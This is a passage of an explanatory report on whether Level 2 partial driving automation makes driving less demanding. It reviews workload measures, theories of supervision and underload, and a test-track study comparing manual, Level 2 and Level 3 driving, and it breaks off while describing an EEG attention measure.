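# Does Level 2 partial automation make driving less demanding? What the evidence shows and why the relief may not come

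## What Level 2 automation does, and how its demands on drivers are measured

Level 2 partial automation systems steer a car and control its speed at the same time, while the driver keeps watching the road and remains responsible for the car. Examples include Tesla's Autopilot, Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise. The name comes from a scale that runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, full automation. SAE International, an engineering standards body, introduced the scale in 2014 and published the current version in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

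Carmakers and regulators describe Level 2 as a way to make driving less demanding. The car does some of the work that the driver used to do, but the driver now has to supervise it. Most of the workload research in the Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a British government review of 59 studies, shows little or no difference between Level 2 and manual driving.

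### Two systems working together

Adaptive cruise control holds a speed the driver sets. When its sensors detect a slower vehicle ahead, it eases off or brakes to keep a following gap, which the driver also sets, then accelerates again once the way is clear. Some versions can follow a queue to a standstill and move off again. Lane centring uses a camera to find the lane markings and makes continuous small steering corrections to keep the car near the middle of the lane.

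Both work continuously while they are on, unlike some features with similar names. Lane *keeping* assistance, for instance, only nudges the car briefly when it reaches a lane line. SAE excludes such momentary interventions from its definition of driving automation.

Either system alone gives Level 1, and together they give Level 2. *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024), a report from PARTS, a data-sharing partnership of carmakers and the US government, calls this combination "active driving assistance". The level depends on which systems are running, not on the car. If lane centring switches off while the cruise control stays on, the driver is back at Level 1.

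*Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020) quotes SAE's 2018 definition of Level 2. Under this definition, the system steers, controls speed, and disengages immediately when the driver wants it to. The driver must do the rest of the driving, supervise the system and intervene whenever safety requires it, decide when to switch it on and off, and take over all the driving immediately if necessary.

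"The rest of the driving" includes noticing and responding to a pedestrian, debris or a merging van. A Level 2 car will often brake for the van, but the driver cannot count on that. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which sets rules for approving such systems, states that they cope with common scenarios and "are not designed to handle each and every situation". The car must also monitor the driver by checking for hands on the wheel, eyes on the road or both. If it detects neither engagement nor a response, it must give warnings and eventually bring itself to a stop. The regulation acknowledges that this equipment detects only physical signs, so it cannot tell whether the driver is mentally paying attention.

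### One journey, driven three ways

A twenty-minute motorway commute might include a long bend, a slow lorry and, near the end, roadworks where cones guide traffic across the old lane markings.

When a commuter drives manually, she steers round bends, brakes behind lorries, and spots traffic cones and follows them. She is responsible for the mistake if she clips one.

With Level 2 she joins the motorway, decides that conditions suit the system and switches it on. The car takes the bend and slows behind the lorry. Her feet rest and her arms do little. She still has to watch the road as before, and now she also has to check that the car is doing what she thinks it is doing. At the roadworks the lane centring may follow the old paint towards the cones, possibly without warning, and she has to notice and steer. If she doesn't, the mistake is still hers. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a chart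 from the US road-safety agency, describes her role as "You drive, you monitor".

With Level 3, conditional automation, the car steers, controls its speed and watches the road wherever its maker designed the system to work, so the driver can read. The driver must take over when the car requests it, for example before roadworks. According to PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public-education handout that reproduces SAE's chart, at Level 2 "you are driving" even with your feet off the pedals, while at Level 3 you are not driving even if you are in the driver's seat. National law determines who is liable for a fault while the Level 3 system is driving. The Department for Transport describes self-driving technology as taking that liability off the driver, but notes that the relevant parts of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 had not yet come into effect.

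So the step from manual driving to Level 2 relieves the hands and feet, and only the step to Level 3 relieves the eyes.

Some researchers argue that the Level 2 driver should not carry all the blame for a crash. In March 2018 Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died when his Tesla Model X hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California. Tesla said the crash could only have happened because Huang was not paying attention, despite the car's warnings. Canellas and Haga, who study how people work with automation in aviation and the military, reply that decades of research had made such lapses foreseeable, and that a designer who can foresee a lapse shares responsibility for it. Their argument is about what the law should conclude, and does not change the driver's assigned duties at Level 2.

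### What carmakers and regulators promise

Tesla tells buyers that Autopilot, properly used, "reduces your overall workload as a driver". UNECE likewise states that these systems "increase comfort and reduce the drivers' workload". *From 'hands-free' to 'eyes-off'* (St. John and Householder, 2026) quotes Tyson Becker, who directs autonomous-vehicle strategy at General Motors, on the "de-stressed drive" that Super Cruise offers commuters. The Department for Transport mentions reduced fatigue as one way driver assistance could improve safety.

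Tesla claims on the product page for its more capable system, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, that cars have seven times fewer collisions with the system engaged. That ratio is hard to interpret without knowing where and when owners engage it. Independent evidence is much less encouraging. In IIHS (2024), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, reported on several years of crash records for Nissan and BMW cars. Jessica Cicchino of the institute found that Nissan Rogues with the Level 2 system had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features. Rogues with automatic braking and adaptive cruise control but no lane centring had 54% fewer. The extra reduction with Level 2 was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to switch the system on, so something else about those cars or their owners probably explains it, possibly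 better headlights. The records did not show whether the system was on at the time of a crash, and newer systems may do better.

David Harkey, the institute's president, concluded that partial automation is "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". If he is right, buyers are paying mostly for ease, which makes it more important to know whether they get it. The rest of this report mainly examines whether partial automation reduces effort and fatigue and makes driving more comfortable, and treats crash rates as a separate question.

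### Level 2 systems on sale in 2026

The most visible difference between products is whether the driver must hold the wheel. Among the cars in IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and Tesla's Autopilot required hands on the wheel, while Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise allowed hands-free driving under certain conditions. Nissan now has a hands-free version as well. Hands-free driving is still Level 2, so drivers must keep their eyes on the road. According to St. John and Householder, GM now offers Super Cruise on more than 20 models, and BlueCruise works on over 130,000 miles of North American road. The systems also differ in how they handle small steering corrections within the lane. The Ford and Nissan systems stay on, while the GM and Tesla systems stop centring the car.

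Until recently, nearly all of these systems were for highways. The exception is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which changes lanes, follows a navigation route and makes turns almost anywhere. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) makes clear that, despite its name, it is still a Level 2 system with a responsible human at the wheel. Other carmakers want to match it. Levin, in *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else*, describes a new BlueCruise that will drive under supervision from highway on-ramp to off-ramp and later, Ford hopes, from door to door. He also lists rival systems due in 2027 from Mercedes-Benz, BMW and Rivian. Mercedes's plans show that whether drivers must hold the wheel is a poor guide to a system's level. DeMattia, in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*, reports that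 drivers will have to keep their hands on the wheel when using its city system but can take them off when using its highway system, at up to 85 mph on approved roads.

The industry calls the most capable of these systems "Level 2++". SAE does not define that level, and the Department for Transport warns that such labels confuse people about what the car can do and what they must do themselves.

European rules are moving in the same direction. The European Transport Safety Council's critical statement, *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), describes standards that UN delegates endorsed in January 2026. These permit hands-off driving on motorways and let the car start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, though the driver stays legally responsible throughout. A new series of amendments to Regulation 171 followed in June, according to UNECE's *Highlights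 from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3* (2026).

Level 3 is hardly available to private buyers. St. John and Householder found no passenger car in production with eyes-off technology in October 2026. A few carmakers had sold such systems in limited markets but withdrawn them. General Motors plans to launch one in 2028. Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst they interviewed, expects customers to pay more readily for eyes-off driving because it could give them back some time. Drivers who use Level 2 as intended don't get that time back.

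Level 2 has spread quickly among new cars but slowly among all cars on the road. PARTS found it in none of the cars from model years 2015 and 2016, 14% of those from 2020 and 33.8% of those from 2023. These figures cover nine carmakers with about 80% of the US market. They exclude Tesla, which fits Autopilot as standard, so the true share was probably somewhat higher. IIHS puts the 2023 figure at more than half, but it counts new models that offered the system, often as an option, rather than cars that had it. Old cars stay in use for a long time (the average US passenger vehicle is 12.8 years old), and the Highway Loss Data Institute expects only 24% of registered US vehicles to have adaptive cruise control with lane centring by 2029, according to a forecast cited by the National Safety Council. The share of new cars is higher in China, where around 70% of new passenger cars have combined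 driver assistance, according to Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026), and more than 30% have a version that follows a navigation route. A mandatory safety standard for these systems takes effect there in January 2027.

### Demand and workload

*Demand* is what the driving or supervising task requires of the driver. *Workload* is the mental resources the driver uses to meet that demand. The two usually rise together, as in heavy rain, but not always. A learner and a taxi driver entering the same roundabout face the same demand, but the learner's workload is far higher.

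A driver can also stop meeting the demands of driving. SAE gives the example of someone who uses adaptive cruise control and fails to watch the road. That person still has the role of driver, "even while s/he is neglecting it", so the demand is the same although the workload has dropped. A low workload score under Level 2 may therefore mean either that the car has made driving easier or that the driver has stopped doing part of the job, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

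Level 2 automation is usually expected to make driving less demanding because the car keeps its lane, speed and distance, so the driver faces less demand from those tasks. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Driver's Arousal and Workload under Partial Vehicle Automation* (2020), an on-road study by University of Utah researchers, includes this argument. The reduced demand from those tasks is hard to dispute, but whether total workload falls depends on how much demand supervision adds and what the driver does with any attention left over.

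### Three ways to measure workload

Researchers can't observe workload directly, so they infer it from what drivers report, how they perform and how their bodies respond. The Department for Transport groups the last two as "objective" measures, but it helps to consider them separately because they are prone to different errors.

The best-known questionnaire for rating workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), developed in the 1980s. After a drive, the driver marks six scales, usually from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time demand, performance, effort and frustration. A high performance score means poor performance, so higher numbers always indicate a heavier load. In the original procedure, the driver also chooses which scale mattered more in each of the 15 possible pairs, and these choices determine each scale's weight. Many researchers skip this step and use the unweighted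 average.

An average can hide a good deal. Suppose one driver gave these invented ratings:

| Scale | Manual driving | Level 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mental demand | 50 | 55 |
| Physical demand | 40 | 15 |
| Time demand | 30 | 30 |
| Performance (high = poor) | 20 | 25 |
| Effort | 45 | 40 |
| Frustration | 15 | 35 |
| **Average** | **33.3** | **33.3** |

The overall score shows no change. In fact the driver's arms and legs had an easier time and the driver found the system annoying.

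Drivers' ratings capture what they notice and remember, including things no instrument can measure, such as whether the drive felt like hard work. They often miss a brief spike in workload in the middle of a long drive. Expectations can also bias them. Someone who has just bought a system advertised as relaxing may be inclined to report feeling relaxed.

The detection response task (DRT) is a behavioural measure of a driver's workload. Every three to five seconds during the drive, a light comes on or a small device vibrates against the skin, and the driver presses a button, normally one strapped to a finger. The researcher records how long each response takes and how many signals the driver misses. The idea is that the more attention driving takes up, the less remains for the signal, so slow responses and misses usually count as signs of higher workload.

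The DRT tracks mental load almost from moment to moment and does not depend on the driver's memory or opinion. It is much less informative about physical effort. It also adds a task of its own, which could matter when the driver otherwise has little to do. Drivers may also respond slowly for reasons other than a heavy load, such as drowsiness. The Utah researchers took slow responses under Level 2 as a sign that drivers were paying more attention to the road, a more favorable interpretation than higher workload. Researchers still dispute what these slow responses mean.

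Researchers estimate drivers' effort and alertness from heart and brain activity. Heart rate tends to rise with effort or stress, and the intervals between beats tend to become more even. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. One common EEG measure is alpha activity, a rhythm of roughly 8 to 12 cycles a second that generally weakens over the back of the head as a person attends more closely to what is in view. Another is the P3a, a response about 0.3 seconds after an unexpected sound, which researchers use as a sign of how much attention the sound drew.

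These signals can be recorded continuously without the driver doing or saying anything, but things other than mental work also affect them. The heart speeds up when a person is nervous, excited or physically active, so a first outing in a car that steers itself could raise the heart rate without adding mental work. Turning the wheel less could also lower it while the mental work stayed the same. In a moving car, muscle and head movements contaminate EEG recordings.

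Researchers often combine methods for this reason. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety study, 71 drivers drove four Level 2 cars on two interstate highways, with and without the automation. The drivers wore a vibrating DRT device, heart electrodes and EEG sensors, and afterwards answered questions about their nervousness, inattention and excitement.

Drivers' own ratings and objective measures of workload do not always agree. The Department for Transport review includes a small 2019 on-road study by Stapel and colleagues in the Netherlands, in which 16 people drove with and without a Level 2 system. They rated their workload with the system as lower than in manual driving or about the same, depending on their experience with automation, but the objective measures indicated that their mental load had increased. Both findings could be correct. A driver may feel relieved because steering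 no longer takes effort, yet have less attention to spare because monitoring the car uses it up.

Traces of the same split appear across the review as a whole. Three of the four studies that found lower workload under Level 2 relied on drivers' ratings, and two of the three that found higher workload used objective measures. These numbers are very small, and two of the four studies that found lower workload took place in simulators, where a lapse of attention cannot hurt anyone. Still, the pattern is reason enough to check whether a report that Level 2 lowers workload is based on drivers' ratings or objective measures.

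## Why supervising a car may take as much effort as driving it

Years before anyone could buy a Level 2 car, the psychologists Young and Stanton (1997) set out two possibilities in *Automotive automation*. Automated systems might demand more attention from drivers, or they might take over so many tasks that drivers had too little to do. Only the second would give drivers relief, and they might then cope badly when they suddenly had to take control.

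### What automation leaves for the driver

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why taking work away from people doesn't necessarily make their job easier. It is mainly about process industries, where operators in a control room monitor largely automatic plants.

Bainbridge argued that designers tend to regard the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, which may not add up to a sensible job. These are mostly checking that the automatic system is working and taking over when it isn't, a job she described as "very boring but very responsible". Skills fade without practice, so an operator who takes over after a long spell of watching may handle the plant like a beginner, even though a fault requires more skill than usual.

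Level 2 fits this description well. Engineers automated steering and speed control and left the driver to notice debris, roadworks and the system's mistakes. Canellas and Haga call this "leftover allocation" and compare it to working with a teammate who alone has the instructions for a job. You may have to finish the job at any moment, without notice, and if it goes wrong the fault is entirely yours. Most people would watch such a teammate constantly, and some would decide it was easier to do the job themselves.

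Bainbridge mentions an experiment, reported by Ephrath in 1980, in which a system performed worse when a computer aided its operator, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer was extra work. A driver who judges how to take each bend and then checks the car's steering against that judgment is doing the same kind of extra work.

Automation sometimes helps. Bainbridge also describes work by Ephrath and Young in which people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. She concluded that help is most useful when the workload is high. A quiet motorway is closer to the simple process. But a driver sees the road directly and feels the car move, which should make it easier to keep track of events than it is for an operator watching instruments. Bainbridge's argument is a good reason to doubt that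 less manual work means less work overall, but we cannot tell from it how much effort the watching takes.

### The effort of watching

Vigilance research addresses that question more directly. In a typical experiment, people watch a repetitive display for rare signals, usually for 40 minutes to several hours, according to *Examining the Role of Task Requirements*. They miss more signals as time passes. Bainbridge, citing experiments from around 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person can watch effectively for only about half an hour when very little happens.

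Researchers long assumed that vigilance tasks were undemanding and that people missed signals because they became drowsy or bored. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) reviewed the evidence in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* and concluded that the tasks are hard. In their view, keeping attention on something that does little to hold it takes effort, which uses up limited mental resources, and as those run down people miss signals and feel strained.

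Grier et al. (2003) cite studies in which people rated the workload of vigilance tasks as substantial. Warm and colleagues report that people also become less engaged and more distressed during these tasks, especially when the task is harder. Perhaps the strongest evidence that these tasks take effort comes from measurements of blood flow in the brain. *Neuroergonomics*, a review of brain research on work, reports that blood flow slows as people start to miss signals, but only if they are actively doing the task. If monotony alone were the cause, blood flow should also slow in people who merely look at the display.

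Researchers still dispute what causes the decline. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* contrasts theories that the task exhausts people with theories that it occupies them too little, so their minds wander. It notes that early theories based on low arousal could not explain why people everywhere find vigilance tasks tiring. It is therefore better established that these tasks take effort than why people miss signals during them.

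Laboratory findings on vigilance are hard to apply directly to cars. A motorway offers far more to look at than a laboratory display. More importantly, manual drivers have to watch the road too, so the need for vigilance makes Level 2 harder than manual driving only if watching is harder for someone who is not steering.

There is some reason to think that supervising a car takes as much effort as driving it. *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton's review of the theory, found that people actively controlling a system consistently detected failures better than people only monitoring it. Early researchers put this down to the feel of the controls. Steering also gives a driver a constant reason to look at the road and constant feedback on whether she has read it correctly, while a supervising driver has to keep looking without either.

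If staying vigilant is the main demand of Level 2 driving, drivers should rate it high for mental demand and effort, and their responses to the detection response task (DRT) should slow as the drive goes on. Their eyes should stay on the road at first and stray later.

### Too little to do

According to the underload theory, most people already find motorway driving manageable, so automation removes work that was not causing difficulty and leaves the driver with too little to do. *From Driver to Supervisor* (Figalová, Bieg and colleagues, 2023) lists three possible results: mental underload, mind-wandering and passive fatigue, which is tiredness from prolonged monotony rather than exertion.

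People may perform poorly under these conditions because they put in too little effort when a task seems easy. Young and Stanton proposed a different explanation, malleable attentional resources theory, in which a person's attentional capacity shrinks when demand is low. Most theories of attention assume that capacity is roughly fixed in the short term, so an easier task leaves more to spare.

Some invented numbers show the difference between fixed and shrinking capacity. Suppose manual driving takes 50 units of attention and correcting a sudden drift out of the lane takes 60. A driver with a capacity of 70 can do either. With Level 2 on, driving takes only 20 units. She can still correct the drift if her capacity stays at 70, but not if it has shrunk to 40.

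Young and Stanton tested this by giving drivers a second task and dividing the number of correct answers by the time they spent looking at it. Drivers with a lower workload gave fewer correct answers per second of looking, which Young and Stanton took as a sign of reduced capacity. This is suggestive, but drivers with little else to do might also look at the second task for longer without hurrying. Young and Stanton's early simulator results fit the wider theory better, because automation reduced workload and a significant proportion of drivers could not effectively take back control when it failed.

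The theory also makes DRT results harder to interpret. If capacity can shrink, a slow response might mean that the driver has less attention to give, not that driving is using more of it. Young and Stanton accept that their theory, if correct, undermines many comparisons based on second tasks.

Underloaded drivers would rate mental demand and effort lower, respond more slowly on the DRT, and let their gaze wander or rest in one place. Underload therefore does not explain why most studies find unchanged ratings. It could still matter on drives that are longer or more monotonous than those in most experiments.

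### Using up the spare attention

Drivers may also respond to an easier task by taking on something else. Young and Stanton mention the par hypothesis, according to which people raise or lower their effort to keep their performance at a personal standard. With this kind of self-regulation, a driver whose Level 2 car takes over steering and speed control would notice that she has attention to spare and start a phone call, look for music or read a message. Her total workload would rise back towards its previous level, although less of it would come from driving.

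Higher speed could have the same effect. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* suggests that drivers who trust the system too much might choose to go faster than they would when driving manually, because they do not notice any increase in risk or effort.

On this theory, partial automation does make driving less demanding, but drivers use the spare attention for other tasks. The clearest sign would be more glances at phones and screens when the system is on. Drivers' workload ratings could rise or fall, depending on whether they count tasks such as phone calls as part of the drive. Figalová and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Jamson and colleagues in which drivers of highly automated cars became more involved with in-car entertainment than they did when driving manually.

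Self-regulation is a less convincing explanation when drivers are told to watch the road and a researcher sits beside them, as in the Utah study of 71 drivers. *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands* (Lohani, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) reports that these drivers tended to disagree that the system let them do more unrelated activities (an average of 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 5) or daydream (2.6). They may have been on their best behaviour, but that would also have kept them off their phones. If workload did not fall in such a study, something other than phone use probably explains it.

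### The work of using an unfamiliar system

Many participants in these experiments had never used Level 2. A new user has to learn what the system can do, keep track of what it is doing and anticipate its mistakes, none of which manual driving requires.

Drivers need time to learn the system's limits because reading the manual is not enough. Bainbridge argued that operators develop useful knowledge of a process only by using it and seeing the results, and that they forget much of what they learn in a classroom. A driver may know from the handbook that lane centring can fail at roadworks, but not know what that failure looks or feels like until it happens.

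The state of the system can also change partway through a manoeuvre. *Multimodal interface and reliability displays* gives the example of a sharp bend where lane centring reaches its limit and returns the steering to the driver, while cruise control stays on. The driver has to realise at once that she must steer but that the car is still controlling its speed. Young and Stanton count collecting this information as an additional task. They also warn that a driver who mistakes the system's state (mode confusion) may end up competing with the computer for control.

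The more often a system makes errors, the more work it takes to anticipate them. *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* reports interviews in which Tesla owners said Autopilot reduced their physical and mental workload on highways. They said the test version of Full Self-Driving, which could do more, increased their workload because they had to supervise it constantly in case it did the wrong thing at the worst time. These owners were technically minded early adopters, so other drivers might find either system harder to supervise.

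In an experiment described in *Adaptive automation*, automatic steering came on when drivers had to look away from the road, and it never failed. Drivers rated their workload lowest with this system, which the paper attributes partly to the steering needing no attention. Level 2 systems do need attention, because the driver has to be ready for them to fail. *Adaptive automation* also warns of "clumsy automation", which helps little in quiet periods and adds supervisory work in busy ones. An example would be a Level 2 system that follows old lane markings into roadworks.

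If unfamiliarity is the main problem, new users should report high mental demand and frustration, respond slowly to the detection response task (DRT) and look often at the instrument panel. These effects should fade with practice, whereas the effort of staying vigilant should remain however well the driver knows the car.

### Why handing over the steering saves so little

Steering probably takes little effort for an experienced driver on a clear motorway, so handing it to the car does little to offset the extra work of supervising. *Effects of cognitive load on driving performance* (Engstrom, Markkula and Victor, 2017) reviewed experiments in which people drove while doing something mentally demanding. The extra load consistently impaired the parts of driving that were unpractised or variable, but it did not impair well-practised, predictable parts and sometimes improved them. If a driver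 can keep her lane while doing another demanding task, lane keeping must use little of the attention that task needs.

Automating lane keeping also does little to free the central vision that a driver needs to recognise a hazard or read a warning on the instrument panel. *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* distinguishes this sharp vision, which people use to read text and recognise objects, from the wider, less detailed vision that they use to judge movement and direction. Lane keeping relies mainly on the wider kind.

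Steering takes more effort in some conditions than in others. Medeiros-Ward, Cooper and Strayer (2013), in *Hierarchical Control and Driving*, found that keeping the lane required more attention when they added gusts of wind to a driving task. Speed control in dense traffic is probably also less automatic than steering along an empty road, so adaptive cruise control may save more effort than lane centring. But drivers may be reluctant to use the system when driving is more demanding. The drivers in the study by Lohani and colleagues said they were uncomfortable giving up control on curvy or hilly roads and in heavier traffic.

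The change in a driver's workload is then roughly:

*supervising the system + learning to use it + any other activities − the steering and speed control saved*

For a new user on an easy road, the last term is small and the first two may be large, so the total could easily be near zero or above it.

### Telling the theories apart

Slow DRT responses can result from either overload or underload, so Lohani and colleagues also measured heart rate and the variation in time between beats. If Level 2 is too demanding, heart rate should rise and the variation should fall, and the opposite should happen if it is boring.

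Several of these theories could also be true at once. If some drivers in a group are working hard to understand the system and others are bored by it, the average might show no change. It therefore helps to look at how each driver's results develop with time and practice, as well as at the average.

| Explanation | Ratings of Level 2 compared with manual driving | DRT responses | Glances | Most useful evidence in its favour |
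|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching is hard work | As high or higher for mental demand and effort | Slower as the drive goes on | On the road at first, straying later | The cost remains after months of practice |
| Too little to do | Lower | Slower | Wandering or fixed in one place | Slower heartbeat and poor responses to failures, despite low ratings |
| Drivers fill the spare attention | Similar, if drivers count the other activities | Slower during those activities | More at phones and screens | Workload falls when drivers have nothing else to do |
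| The system is unfamiliar | Higher for mental demand and frustration | Slower at first | More at the instrument panel | The cost disappears with practice |
| Steering took little effort anyway | Lower for physical demand, similar for mental demand | Little change | Little change | More relief in wind or on difficult roads |

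## A test-track comparison of manual, Level 2 and Level 3 driving

Comparing Level 2 only with manual driving cannot separate the effect of handing over steering and speed control from the effect of supervising the car. Adding Level 3 helps, because the car does the same work but the driver doesn't have to watch. Figalová and colleagues compared all three on a test track near Stuttgart and concluded that drivers "may not readily experience the benefits of partial automation". Their study appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in the *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies* in 2024.

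### Three drives in the same car

The researchers recruited 30 German drivers aged 22 to 64. Most drove every day, but none had experience of automated vehicles. Each took a prototype VW Golf round a 2-kilometre loop on a former military landing strip, at 50 km/h on the straights and 20 km/h in the bends. They spent about 17 minutes in each of the three modes, in an order that varied between drivers. A safety driver sat in the passenger seat, ready to intervene. Bosch, a car-parts supplier, provided the car and the track and employed one of the researchers.

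Before each drive, the participants watched a video about what the car could do and what their task was. For manual driving, they had to keep to the two speeds. For Level 2, they had to supervise the system constantly and intervene if it failed. For Level 3, the researchers told them that the car could handle most situations, that it would alert them in advance if they needed to take over, and that until then they could relax and enjoy the ride. The car never alerted them to take over, and they had no non-driving task in any of the drives.

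About seven minutes into the Level 2 drive, the safety driver triggered a fault that made the car drift slowly to the right on a straight stretch with nothing to hit. If the participant didn't steer back into the lane, the safety driver did, without explaining why. Six of the 30 participants failed to notice the drift, although they had just watched a video telling them to supervise the car at all times. This doesn't show that Level 2 made them less observant, because the other two drives had no comparable test.

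Apart from the staged drift, the car drove identically in Level 2 and Level 3, using satellite positioning to follow the same route at the same speeds. Any real difference in how demanding the two felt must therefore come from the instructions or the drift.

### Rated workload fell only in Level 3

At the end of each drive, the participants drove manually back to the starting point and filled in the NASA-TLX. Their scores appear to be on a scale from 0 to 20 rather than the more common 0 to 100.

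| Scale | Manual | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mental demand | 6.8 | 7.4 | 3.8 |
| Performance (high = poor) | 4.2 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Effort | 6.3 | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| Frustration | 4.7 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| **Average of all six scales** | **5.4** | **5.9** | **3.0** |

On the two scales not shown separately, participants rated physical demand lower in Level 3 than in the other two modes, and time demand about the same in all three. Ratings for Level 2 and manual driving did not differ by a statistically significant amount on any of the six scales, including physical demand, even though participants had less steering and pedal work in Level 2.

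The preprint misstates one of its main results, giving the average gap between manual driving and Level 3 as 3.508 points. It also puts Level 2 at 0.467 points above manual driving and 2.88 points above Level 3, so the gap must be 2.41, which matches the averages in the table. The number 3.508 is almost certainly the *t* statistic, which is the gap divided by its standard error. If so, the standard error is about 0.69, which also reproduces the preprint's *p*-value for Level 2 against manual driving. The error doesn't affect the conclusion, but quoting 3.508 as the gap overstates the relief from Level 3 by almost half.

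With the corrected figure, the average rating was 2.4 points lower in Level 3, where participants didn't have to watch the car drive, than in manual driving. In Level 2, where they had to supervise the same car and it had one fault, the average was 2.9 points higher than in Level 3. Most of what participants found demanding about manual driving on this track therefore seems to have remained in Level 2, even though their hands and feet had little to do. This counts against the underload theory, which predicts lower ratings for Level 2, at least over 17 minutes. Phone calls and other activities can't explain why the ratings stayed up, because the participants had none.

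Participants in the Stuttgart experiment had nothing to do in Level 3 except sit there, so it measured Level 3 at its most restful. Level 3 might not have brought the same relief if they had used their freedom to do something else. In *Physiological indicators of driver workload during car-following scenarios and takeovers*, Radhakrishnan, Merat and colleagues (2022) asked one group in a driving simulator to monitor an automated car and another to play a game while the car drove. Players had to find the upward-pointing arrow in a grid on a touchscreen, with a £5 prize for beating a target score. Workload was higher for the people playing the game than for those monitoring the car, and higher than in manual driving.

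### Does "no significant difference" mean no difference?

Figalová and colleagues had predicted that ratings for Level 2 and manual driving would not differ significantly, and they counted the result as confirming this. But a small or noisy experiment is more likely to produce a non-significant result, so weak evidence makes such a prediction easier to fulfil. To show that two modes are about equally demanding, researchers would have to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, and then show that the data rule out anything larger.

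The figures in the preprint imply a 95% confidence interval for Level 2 from about 0.9 points below manual driving to 1.8 points above it. Level 2 could therefore have made driving slightly easier or noticeably harder, but it is unlikely to have reduced demand by anything close to the 2.4 points seen with Level 3.

Even the direction of the difference between manual and Level 2 driving is uncertain. *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (Figalová, Bieg and colleagues, 2023), an earlier report on the same experiment, analysed 23 drivers. Its figures appear to be sums of the six scales. Divided by six, they put manual driving about half a point above Level 2, whereas the later analysis of 30 drivers put it about half a point below. Neither difference was significant, so neither is a sound basis for an argument.

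The staged fault might explain the lack of relief. Compared with manual driving, Level 2 scored worst on frustration (2.0 points higher) and performance (1.3 points higher), the scales a fault would be most likely to affect. Someone who caught the drift late, or who felt the safety driver correct it without knowing why, might well be annoyed or feel that they had done badly. The fault may therefore explain why Level 2 scored slightly worse overall. But on the other four scales, Level 2 still averages only about 0.1 points lower than manual driving, whereas Level 3 averages 3 points lower.

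This calculation doesn't remove every effect of the fault. Participants who had seen the car drift once may have watched it more closely for the remaining ten minutes, which would have raised their ratings for mental demand and effort too. A second Level 2 drive without a fault would have shown how much this mattered. But real Level 2 systems do make mistakes, and a driver who never sees one may stop supervising, so a faultless drive would not necessarily have been a fairer test.

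The instructions may also have influenced the ratings directly. If a researcher tells people they can relax and enjoy the ride, some will probably report that it was relaxing. This could have exaggerated the difference between Level 2 and Level 3, but it matters less for the comparison between Level 2 and manual driving.

A self-steering car was equally new to participants in Level 2 and Level 3, so general excitement or nervousness about it can't easily explain why only Level 3 brought relief. But only Level 2 required them to learn how to supervise the car, so experienced users might find it less demanding than these participants did. The researchers suspected that Level 2's benefits would be especially hard to obtain for novices and on short drives.

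Few people's arms or legs get tired in 17 minutes of driving at 50 km/h, which may be why the participants did not rate Level 2 as physically easier. Boredom and fatigue from monitoring also had little time to build up, so a longer drive could have made Level 2 look better or worse.

It is equally hard to tell which way the empty track biased the results. Traffic gives a supervising driver more to check, but it also gives a manual driver more to do, so Level 2 might reduce effort more there. Participants found even manual driving fairly easy, rating its workload at 5.4 on average on a scale that probably went up to 20. This left limited room for a lower rating, although Level 3 did receive one. In real traffic, drivers new to automation in a Dutch study by Stapel and colleagues, *Automated driving reduces perceived workload* (2019), also rated manual and Level 2 driving about equally, while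 Kim and colleagues found higher workload ratings for Level 2 on British roads.

### Measuring attention with unexpected sounds

The researchers also measured the P3a, the brain's response to an unexpected sound. During each drive, the participants wore an EEG cap and headphones that played a sound about every one and a half seconds. Of the 630 sounds, 450 were the same beep, 90 were a beep of a different pitch, and 90 were unexpected noises, such as a laugh, a helicopter or an animal. The researchers told the participants that the sounds were unrelated to their task and that they could ignore them.

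Psychologists call this a passive oddball task. Drivers don't have to press a button, as they do in the detection response task, so it interferes less with what they are doing. It works because an unexpected sound draws some attention even when people have no reason to listen. The brain registers the sound after about 100 to 150 milliseconds. Between about 250 and 400 milliseconds, it evaluates what the sound is and whether it matters, which produces the P3a. If the sound is irrelevant, attention returns to the main task at around 500 to 600 milliseconds.

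A single P3a is too small to pick out from everything else in an EEG recording, so the researchers averaged the responses to many sounds. They then subtracted the average response to the common beep from the average response to the unexpected noises. This left the extra response that the surprise produced, which they measured over the front of the head in a 50-millisecond window around its peak.

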